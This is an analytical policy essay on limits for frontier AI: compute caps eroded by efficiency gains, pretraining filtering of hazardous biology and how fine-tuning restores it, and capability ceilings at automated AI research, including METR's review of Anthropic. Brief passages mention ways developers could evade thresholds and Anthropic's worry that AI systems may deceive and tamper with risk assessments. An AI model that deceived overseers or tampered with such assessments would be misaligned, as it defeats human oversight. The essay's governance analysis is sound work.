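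GPT-5 is the clearest case of compute and ability moving in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely spent less training compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With unchanged methods, a gain of that size would have taken about 28 times as much compute. A cap on training compute set between the amounts used for the two models would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable GPT-5.

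Until then, advocates of compute thresholds could point to a consistent record. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that the leading language models had always been those trained with the most compute. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, also in Transformer, points out that GPT-5 should have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, based on the pattern of earlier releases.

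The exception may have been temporary. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, and Fithian's estimate of the chips used to train GPT-6 Astra would imply at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP, even if they were no faster than H100s. Developers still want large training runs, and the best model may usually be one trained with a lot of compute. But a ceiling has to keep every model below a certain level of capability, including models trained with less compute a year later.

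Developers can also keep compute out of the count through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", because most rules count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with about 3 percent of the training compute. The compute used for reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, often goes uncounted too. A regulator could add the teacher's and reward models' compute to the total, but according to the joint essay, nobody knows how much ability each contributes or how they interact.

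Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pre-training compute. They accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, but thought it unlikely to advance a model by several generations. They also reasoned that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training and that developers repeated it too often to recount each time. That advice no longer works well for models with heavy reasoning training, though it still makes sense for the many small adaptations that other companies make to a published model.

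### Small models that are dangerous in one field

Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. Data quality matters more for these tools, and researchers know little about how their abilities grow with compute.

President Biden's executive order tried to deal with this by setting a lower threshold for biological models. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) shows that the lower threshold led to both kinds of error. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but did not appear much riskier than earlier models. Galactica-120B, which can also work with biological sequences, was probably not subject to the lower threshold because most of its training data was not biological. A developer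 could deliberately avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

A general cap of 10^26 FLOP would allow almost every specialised biological model. A cap low enough to stop them would also stop most useful language models, and many universities and small companies could still reach it. Compute is therefore a poor basis for limiting the danger from these models, whatever its merits for general-purpose models.

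### What people add when the model runs

A model can become more capable after training if its users let it reason for longer, or have it write many answers and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could raise a model below a training threshold to the level of models above it. The gains flatten out, however, and someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual computation might be unable to use most of it. Tools can also make a model more capable. Claude Code, for example, makes Anthropic's model a much better programmer by connecting it to files, databases and other software. Companies also build products from several models, each of which may be below the limit, and most rules do not specify whether to add up their compute. A regulator could try to limit computation at run time too, but would have to track every customer's use of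 the model.

### A fixed cap over three years

Suppose governments agree that no training run may use more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers obey, but their methods improve. To find out what the cap still restrains, a regulator can calculate effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency since the cap began:

effective compute = training compute × g^t

Here g is the yearly gain and t is the number of years. At a threefold gain, the same budget yields 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much effective compute after three years, and at a sixfold gain it yields 216 times as much. To keep effective compute constant, governments would have to divide the cap by the same factor.

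| Yearly gain in efficiency | Worth of the same budget after three years | Cap that holds effective compute still | H100 chips that could reach that cap in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 time | 10^26 FLOP | about 98,000 |
| 3-fold | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | about 3,600 |
| 6-fold | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 450 |
| 16-fold | 4,096 times | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | about 24 |
| 60-fold | 216,000 times | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | less than one |

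The last column assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their top speed. At the start, a violator would need one of the largest data centres in the world to exceed the cap within a month. After three years of sixfold annual gains, 450 chips would be enough. When drafting their treaty, MIRI's researchers were already unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a cluster of 1,000 chips. After three years of 60-fold annual gains, inspectors would have to worry about single chips, though it is hard to believe that such a rate could last that long.

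A safety margin shrinks in the same way. If governments capped training compute at a tenth of what a dangerous model would need with current methods, the margin would last about 25 months with efficiency tripling each year, and 15 months with it rising sixfold each year. At the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, where efficiency does not improve, the margin would last indefinitely.

These calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in runs of every size. Ho and colleagues assume this too, because they lack the data to test it, but they note that the savings might be greater at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) casts some doubt on the assumption, finding that Hernandez and Brown's estimate could change about tenfold depending on whether they matched an easy or a difficult level of performance. If small runs gain less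 than large ones, governments would not have to lower the cap as far as the table suggests, but a high cap that stayed fixed would weaken faster.

The example also assumes that research continues at the same pace under the cap, but it might slow down. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes how a University of Chicago team reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran small tests of its own. The team found that the most important advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A cap on each run would prevent some of that work. But developers could still run any number of smaller experiments, and experiments already took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

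### Hooker's objection and the reply

Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere For AI, concluded in 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. These comparisons somewhat overstate the point because they count parameters rather than training compute. A small model can be trained on much more text than a large one, which narrows the gap in compute. The trend is still real, and it agrees with the later estimates of efficiency.

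Hooker's objection to the choice of numbers is harder to answer. No law or order explained why danger should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and she doubts that anyone could have justified either number. Scaling laws reliably predict only a model's error in predicting text, and researchers often derive them from fewer than 100 models. Coding skill has improved fairly regularly as compute increased, but many other abilities have not improved so regularly. Compute also doesn't measure the difference between two otherwise identical models when only one has had safety training.

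Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay overlooks the purpose of thresholds. They think compute should only be used to select models for closer evaluation, and that the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. They also distinguish rising efficiency from evasion, because better methods arrive gradually as the whole field learns, and a developer cannot produce them on demand to avoid a rule. They argue that regulators therefore have time to adjust the threshold.

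This is a good defence of a filter, since a false alarm does little harm and regulators can catch some dangerous small models by other means. But it doesn't justify a compute ceiling. Heim and Koessler themselves say that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements, and a ban on training is among the most burdensome and final requirements possible.

A ceiling would also give developers a stronger reason to look for ways around it than a reporting threshold does, because they would gain far more by avoiding a ban than by avoiding a reporting requirement. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that even a reporting threshold gives developers, who already want to save compute, another reason to use less. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a short policymakers' version of Hooker's case, likewise expects some developers to limit their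 training compute and improve their models by other means.

### Lowering the cap, moving it or slowing research

Governments could lower the cap on a schedule. They would have to guess the rate, and small errors in the guess would grow quickly. If they divided the cap by three every year while efficiency actually rose tenfold, effective compute would be 37 times too high after three years. If they made the opposite mistake, the cap would be 37 times lower than necessary. They could correct the schedule by testing what new models can do, but then the ceiling would depend on capability tests after all. The joint essay by Epoch AI and the Google DeepMind writers adds that regular updates would be enough if only pre-training improved, whereas developers are changing the whole process. (A limit on prediction error would at least follow improvements in pre-training without a schedule.)

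A falling cap also affects more people each year. Heim and Koessler describe this as a dilemma, because rising efficiency both makes smaller runs more dangerous and lets start-ups and academics reach any given level of ability. They add that governments may not need to lower a threshold as fast as efficiency rises, because society may become better at defending itself. If the threshold is used as a filter, adjusting it is a manageable administrative problem. If it is used as a ceiling, scheduled reductions can work for a few years, provided the cap starts high, the margin is wide and efficiency rises as slowly as the low estimates suggest.

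Hooker would prefer a relative threshold. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index that included compute and other signs of risk, then examine the top 5 to 10 percent. The European Union defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60 percent of the median, so the line moves as incomes grow. A relative threshold works well as a filter because regulators have a predictable number of models to study and never have to revise the threshold by hand.

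A ban on the top tenth of models makes little sense as a ceiling, because some models will always be in the top tenth, whether or not any of them is dangerous. If governments banned those models, the next year's top tenth would be weaker models, and the ban would then cover those too. A cap tied to the largest existing run, like Kumar and Manning's moving threshold, has the opposite fault, because it rises whenever a larger run sets a new record.

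The remaining option is to slow the growth in efficiency itself, as the MIRI treaty would do by banning research into better training methods. Only this measure would keep a fixed cap meaningful. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), written by supporters of compute governance, accepts that progress in hardware and software will otherwise erode many such measures.

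If the Chicago team is right, governments could make the largest algorithmic advances harder to find and confirm without banning any ideas, by limiting the total compute that a company spends on experiments. This would do less to slow the steady flow of smaller advances. Hyperdimensional notes that these appear weekly, often in public papers, and that universities and Chinese companies have a strong reason to look for them because they are short of chips. If much of the gain comes from better data, a ban on algorithm research would not prevent that part. To stop a scientist from cleaning up a data set, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers as well as data centres.

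## Limits on what a model is trained on

If better data explains much of the recent gain in efficiency, a regulator might want to limit data as well as compute. The regulator could cap the quantity of data, measured in tokens or in hours of practice on simulated tasks, or ban particular content, such as detailed virology, in any amount.

### Caps on quantity

Suppose a rule limited each model to 15 trillion training tokens. A model with 200 billion active parameters could then use up to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, by the formula for training compute. But a developer could use ten times the compute on the same text by making the model ten times as large. A compute cap already limits size and data together, so adding a token cap would do little.

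A cap on the hours a model spends practising would largely duplicate a compute cap, since a good compute rule already counts the compute used to generate practice attempts. Hours are also a poor unit because thousands of copies of a model can practise at once, and faster chips fit more attempts into the same hour.

Compute caps and data caps differ when a model trains on the same text several times. Each pass adds to training compute, but a rule that counted only distinct tokens would ignore the repeats. Earlier research cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found diminishing returns after about four passes. A developer limited to 15 trillion distinct tokens could therefore get useful training from perhaps 60 trillion tokens, counting repeats.

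Compute caps and token caps also treat generated data differently. A compute cap can leave out the computation used to generate text bought from another developer, while a token cap would at least count the text's tokens. The count would be crude, because a page from a leading model would count the same as a page from an old internet forum. But exempting generated text would make the token cap meaningless, because developers can produce as much of it as they like.

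### Removing hazardous material before pre-training

Most safeguards train a model to refuse certain requests but leave its dangerous knowledge in place. Users can often get round a refusal with a carefully worded prompt, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A ban on dangerous training content would keep the knowledge out of the model from the start.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration between EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. They listed about 6,000 terms typical of papers on hazardous biology and flagged every document that contained at least two of them, which came to 8.4 percent of the 410 million documents in their pre-training data. They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the filtering.

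The strictest filter deleted every flagged document in both pre-training and a shorter final stage with more scientific text. A milder filter did the same in pre-training, but in the final stage it passed flagged documents to a small language model, which kept those that looked harmless. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered model, lists the scores. Random guessing would score 25 percent on either hazard test.

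| Test | No filter | Milder filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer judged separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

The filters removed most of the hazardous knowledge that the tests could detect, with almost no loss of general ability. The multiple-choice scores stayed well above chance, perhaps because the models could still eliminate some wrong answers. But even the unfiltered model was weak, and the questions cover background facts that are harmless on their own. The experiment does not measure whether anyone could build a weapon with the model's help.

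Anthropic got a smaller effect from a broader filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a "medium"-sized model on the rest. Its score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chance was again 25 percent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance. Scores in general knowledge, coding and prose did not fall significantly.

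Deleting whole documents discards harmless text and still misses hazardous sentences in documents about something else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested deleting individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering. The largest token-filtered model scored roughly at chance on two medical exams. Its performance fell slightly in biology and did not fall in other subjects.

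The effect grew with model size, but the largest models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Developers may also be reluctant to delete text as they run short of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds that with enough compute, training a language model on unfiltered data can work best, although it studied filters for quality rather than for hazards.

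### How much later training restores

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers to restore the missing knowledge. After about 10,000 steps, the models had improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. A model whose knowledge had only been suppressed after training recovered it much sooner, even when the extra training used ordinary Wikipedia articles. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, restoring a token-filtered model's medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading method of erasing knowledge after training.

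Still, 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, and the attack took 17 hours on two chips. No compute limit discussed so far would prevent it. O'Brien and colleagues think a shortage of good data would hinder an attacker more. They note that the dataset they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers over $200,000. EleutherAI accepts in its *Deep Ignorance* post about the study that filtering would not withstand an attacker with unlimited high-quality data.

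The filtered models also did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A model with a search engine could therefore make up for much of what its training left out. But a person who can find the right passage needs the model less.

Newer methods train the model on the hazardous material but store what it learns separately. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate a model's knowledge of biology in a chosen set of parameters, which the developer then deletes. On models trained on Wikipedia, this removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of general knowledge, and it was less affected by mislabelled articles. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes how to get several versions of a model from one training run, each close to what training separately on filtered data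 would have produced. A developer could give trusted scientists the full version and everyone else a reduced one.

A strict ban on content would forbid these methods, even though the public would get much the same model. Such a ban has some justification, because someone could steal the full version before it is deleted.

### Biological models and pathogen data

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data but did not restrict the data itself. Some developers have voluntarily excluded data from training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral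 proteins. Both models did worse on tasks involving the excluded viruses.

That October 2026 study set out to measure how much further training would undo such exclusions, which was still an open question. The data for such training are often easy to get. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jaspreet Pannu objects to posting risky data online where nobody can track who downloads it. She also says that developers have no expert guidance on which data are dangerous, so some guess.

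Pannu and others want to control access to the data. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls around the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where biologists agreed on limits for genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts pathogen data into five levels by how much they could add to dangerous abilities. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) focuses on new data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would instead apply graded access to the finished tools, with checks on who the users are.

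Controls on new data look practical because good biological data are hard to produce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a US National Academies report, notes that high-quality datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein structures. A laboratory that has spent years measuring how mutations affect transmission could keep its results behind a login, as hospitals do with patient records. The controls would need a fast procedure for exceptions because they would be hardest to maintain during an outbreak, when scientists everywhere need the data quickly.

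### Whether a content limit could hold back AI research

Virology suits a content ban because the dangerous facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is why their filter worked. When other teams had removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Abusive behaviour does not depend on precise knowledge, so deleting documents may not prevent it.

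Automating AI research takes some specialist knowledge, but mostly it takes skill in programming, mathematics and reasoning about experiments. A model learns these skills from the same material that makes it useful to ordinary customers. If a regulator removed every machine learning paper from the training data, the model could still program, and it could look up the papers. The regulator would have to ban most code and mathematics to remove the underlying skills, and few customers would want the resulting model.

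Reasoning training can also produce gains that a filter on human documents would not affect. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, made its large gain in mathematics through reinforcement learning.

This case against content limits is plausible, but apparently no published experiment tests it directly. Rathi and Radford's results cast some doubt on it, because medicine is a whole profession rather than a narrow speciality, and they removed most of it while leaving biology nearly intact. Machine learning might be just as separable. But their models were too small to do any research, and the medical tests mostly measured knowledge.

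A better test would compare two strong models trained in the same way, except that one's training data would exclude papers, code and discussions about machine learning. Both would then attempt AI research tasks with access to the machine learning literature. If the filtered model did much worse on these tasks but matched the other at ordinary programming, a content limit could work. The experiment would be expensive because it needs models good enough to do AI research.

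A regulator might achieve more by restricting the tasks a model is trained to perform than by restricting the text it is trained on. Developers could be allowed to train models on ordinary programming tasks but not on tasks such as speeding up a program that trains AI models. Even then, much of the skill learned from the permitted tasks would probably carry over to the banned ones. Chen and colleagues suggest the more modest step of filtering training data to remove papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers.

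### Checking a dataset before training

An inspector would first need access to all the data and could then run a filter like O'Brien and colleagues', which took about a day and a half on 80 H100s and used less than 1 percent of the compute for training. After approving the data, the inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Rerunning parts of the training later would help confirm that the developer had used only those files.

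This procedure can show that the data have not changed, but somebody still has to decide whether they are acceptable. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, value compute as an objective measure, but assessing content is much more a matter of judgement. For example, the word "virus" may belong to virology or to computer security, depending on the sentence. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made the filter much less effective.

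A classifier can also do well in testing and fail in use. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier that scored highest on their artificial test documents was too expensive to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. The model trained on the data filtered this way had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data.

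People could not do this checking by hand. O'Brien and colleagues' keywords flagged 35 million pre-training documents, and reading them at one minute each would take one person nearly 300 working years. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on about 27 times as much text as their models.

Small oversights matter more with data than with chips. An inspector who misses one chip in a hundred undercounts by 1 percent, but the 1 percent of a dataset that an inspector misses could contain the one detailed protocol that the ban was meant to exclude. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from scattered phrases in otherwise English documents. Data are also easier to hide, since a banned collection can fit on a portable drive. And much of the material for reinforcement learning does not exist until the model generates it during training.

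Developers would resist opening their datasets to inspectors. EleutherAI says they keep the data secret for competitive reasons and for fear of copyright suits. Their public descriptions are brief. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions filters for sexual content and personal information, and promises "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" in future. An inspector could not use such a description to verify that a developer had obeyed a ban on training with virology data.

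Giving governments the access they would need also creates a risk of censorship. *Position* (2026), an essay on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that filtering can be used to suppress specific information. Simple keyword filters can remove a historical event from what a model learns, and more advanced classifiers can remove a point of view. An inspectorate that could keep virology out of every model would also have the tools to exclude political history.

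## A ceiling set at the automation of AI research

If data limits cannot easily keep a model from learning to do AI research, a ceiling could be set at that ability itself. Developers would have to stop before a model could replace the people who build AI. This ability is the leading candidate for a capability threshold because a system that improves its successors could soon lead to the other dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for it in their safety policies, but they define it so differently that a company could be past one threshold and far from another.

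### The argument from self-improvement

The case for stopping at this point has four premises:

1. AI systems will become able to do most of the work that makes AI models more capable.
2. Models will then improve much faster than they do now.
3. Faster improvement will bring other dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to test each new model.
4. The people who set and enforce limits will not speed up to the same extent.

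If all four are true, the last good time to stop is before the first comes about. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, accepts something close to the third. It warns that automating AI research alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats it lists, including biological weapons, "develop very quickly".

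Automated research would also weaken limits on compute. If it made efficiency improve sixfold every six months instead of every year, a tenfold safety margin would last under eight months instead of 15. Anthropic also worries that by this stage AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be good enough at deception to tamper with it.

Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Researchers call the feedback loop recursive self-improvement, and a simple formula shows when it would run away:

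time to build the next generation = time to build the last one × h / s

Here h is the difficulty of building the next generation relative to the last, and s is the factor by which the last generation sped up research. Suppose the last generation took 12 months and each new one doubles the speed of research (s = 2). If every generation is equally hard to build (h = 1), the next takes six months and the one after that three, and in theory all later generations would arrive within a year. If each is twice as hard as the last (h = 2), every generation still takes 12 months. If each is three times as hard (h = 3), the next takes 18 months and the one after that 27. Nobody has a reliable value for h.

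### Experiments, chips and human judgement

Sceptics reply that AI cannot hurry every part of research. New methods need testing, tests need chips, and a million automated researchers would have to share the chips the company already has. A standard formula from computing gives the effect:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

This time p is the share of research time that AI shortens, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part of the work. If half of the time goes to waiting for experiments, AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace of research. The University of Chicago finding that the most important algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute supports this objection.

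The need for human judgement may also limit how far AI research can be automated. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two cases are very few, and both companies have since released stronger models, but the cases suggest that engineering is easier to automate than judging which results are worth having.

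These limits can change. A good researcher learns more from each experiment, and an automated researcher could look for methods that need fewer chips. Even if the need to run experiments limited the speed-up to a factor of two, regulators would have half as long to react to each new model. The objection weakens predictions of an explosion within months more than it weakens the case for the ceiling.

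Another objection is that this ceiling would forbid the AI help with alignment research that makes a pause attractive. Models able to do the research Kokotajlo hopes for could almost certainly improve AI as well. A regulator might permit such models but restrict their use to safety research, or impose a waiting period before a new model may help build the next. Inspectors would then have to monitor what the models were working on, which is harder than checking whether they exist.

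### How the three developers define the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower level, High, when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the upper level, Critical, if it is a superhuman research scientist. It also reaches Critical if it makes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

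Anthropic also sets out two ways to cross its threshold. Its models cross it if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if the rate of progress in overall capability doubles and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

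The first wording of the doubling test, from February 2026, could mean either that progress had doubled or that researchers had become twice as productive, according to Anthropic's record of changes. The April revision specified progress, and the July version, the latest that Anthropic lists for 2026, adds an example. If compute and efficiency each normally triple in a year, models gain the equivalent of a 9-fold scale-up. At double that rate, they would make two years' gains in one, or 81-fold. Researchers could double their output without coming close to that, because doubling the research input rarely doubles progress.

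By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would produce a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year. The two companies count progress differently, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI's speed test is clearly far harder to meet.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates accelerating AI research from automating it. AI reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, though the framework gives no figure for "substantially". It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at a comparable cost. "Any team" could mean a single team or every team, and AI may be able to do one team's work years before it can do the work of them all.

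OpenAI's High level describes AI that serves as an extra worker, while the research-scientist, full-substitution and automation tests describe AI that replaces one. The other three describe a change in the speed of progress. None of the companies defines its threshold by a list of tasks, although much of their evidence comes from tasks.

The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ. OpenAI will not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. Its framework calls for halting development until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards must achieve, which makes Critical the closest of these thresholds to a ceiling. Anthropic plans tighter security, logs of all critical development work and outside review, but it does not promise to stop development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the *Preparedness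 Framework* remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman research-scientist" differs from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It also points out that the safety report for GPT-5.5 lists outside testers for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement, so OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had reached the point where it must stop.

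### From a definition to a measurement

A task is the easiest of these to measure. Testers can give the model a piece of research, set a time limit and grade the result before anyone uses the model for real work. OpenAI relied on evidence of this kind when it announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that works under human direction and completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By OpenAI's measurements, people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that ran for four to eight hours. Much of the difficulty of research is in turning a vague question into a well-defined task, which the intern does not have to do.

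A company cannot practically remove all its researchers to test whether a model can replace them, so it has to rely on indirect evidence. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Leading still means working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. But a quarter of the work may contribute much less than a quarter of the progress, and half a year of growth is weak evidence about whether the hardest parts of the research will be automated too.

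Companies also estimate productivity gains from AI by counting lines of code and surveying staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Surveys are also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a fourfold gain very unlikely if it means that AI is as useful as letting every employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings as well as at the keyboard.

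Anthropic measures the speed of progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a score that can be compared across years. It draws one line through the scores of its older models and another through those of its newer ones, then divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 would mean that progress had become twice as fast. In September 2026, its report on Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration, though thezvi gives the report's estimate as at least 1.5. The report on Claude Haiku 5.5 put the figure at 1.7.

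### METR's review at Anthropic

The most detailed outside check on these figures is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

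The reviewers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount. They also read staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The capability index gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

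METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions two reasons the estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

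METR's ratio is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku report because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. As thezvi notes, someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. A regulator who measured acceleration when models were released would have missed part of it.

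In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the rate of progress might only double. By the speed-up formula, this would happen if about 45 percent of the work ran no faster than before.

The review is also relevant to the sceptics' objection. METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as new information arrived, and it isn't confident that it has found them all.

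Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

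That is a reasonable argument against publication, though also a self-serving one for a company with trade secrets. It would not justify keeping the evidence from a government inspector bound to secrecy. Even an inspector with full access might not reach a firm conclusion, because researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

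In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research and that its survey evidence was weak. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

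METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

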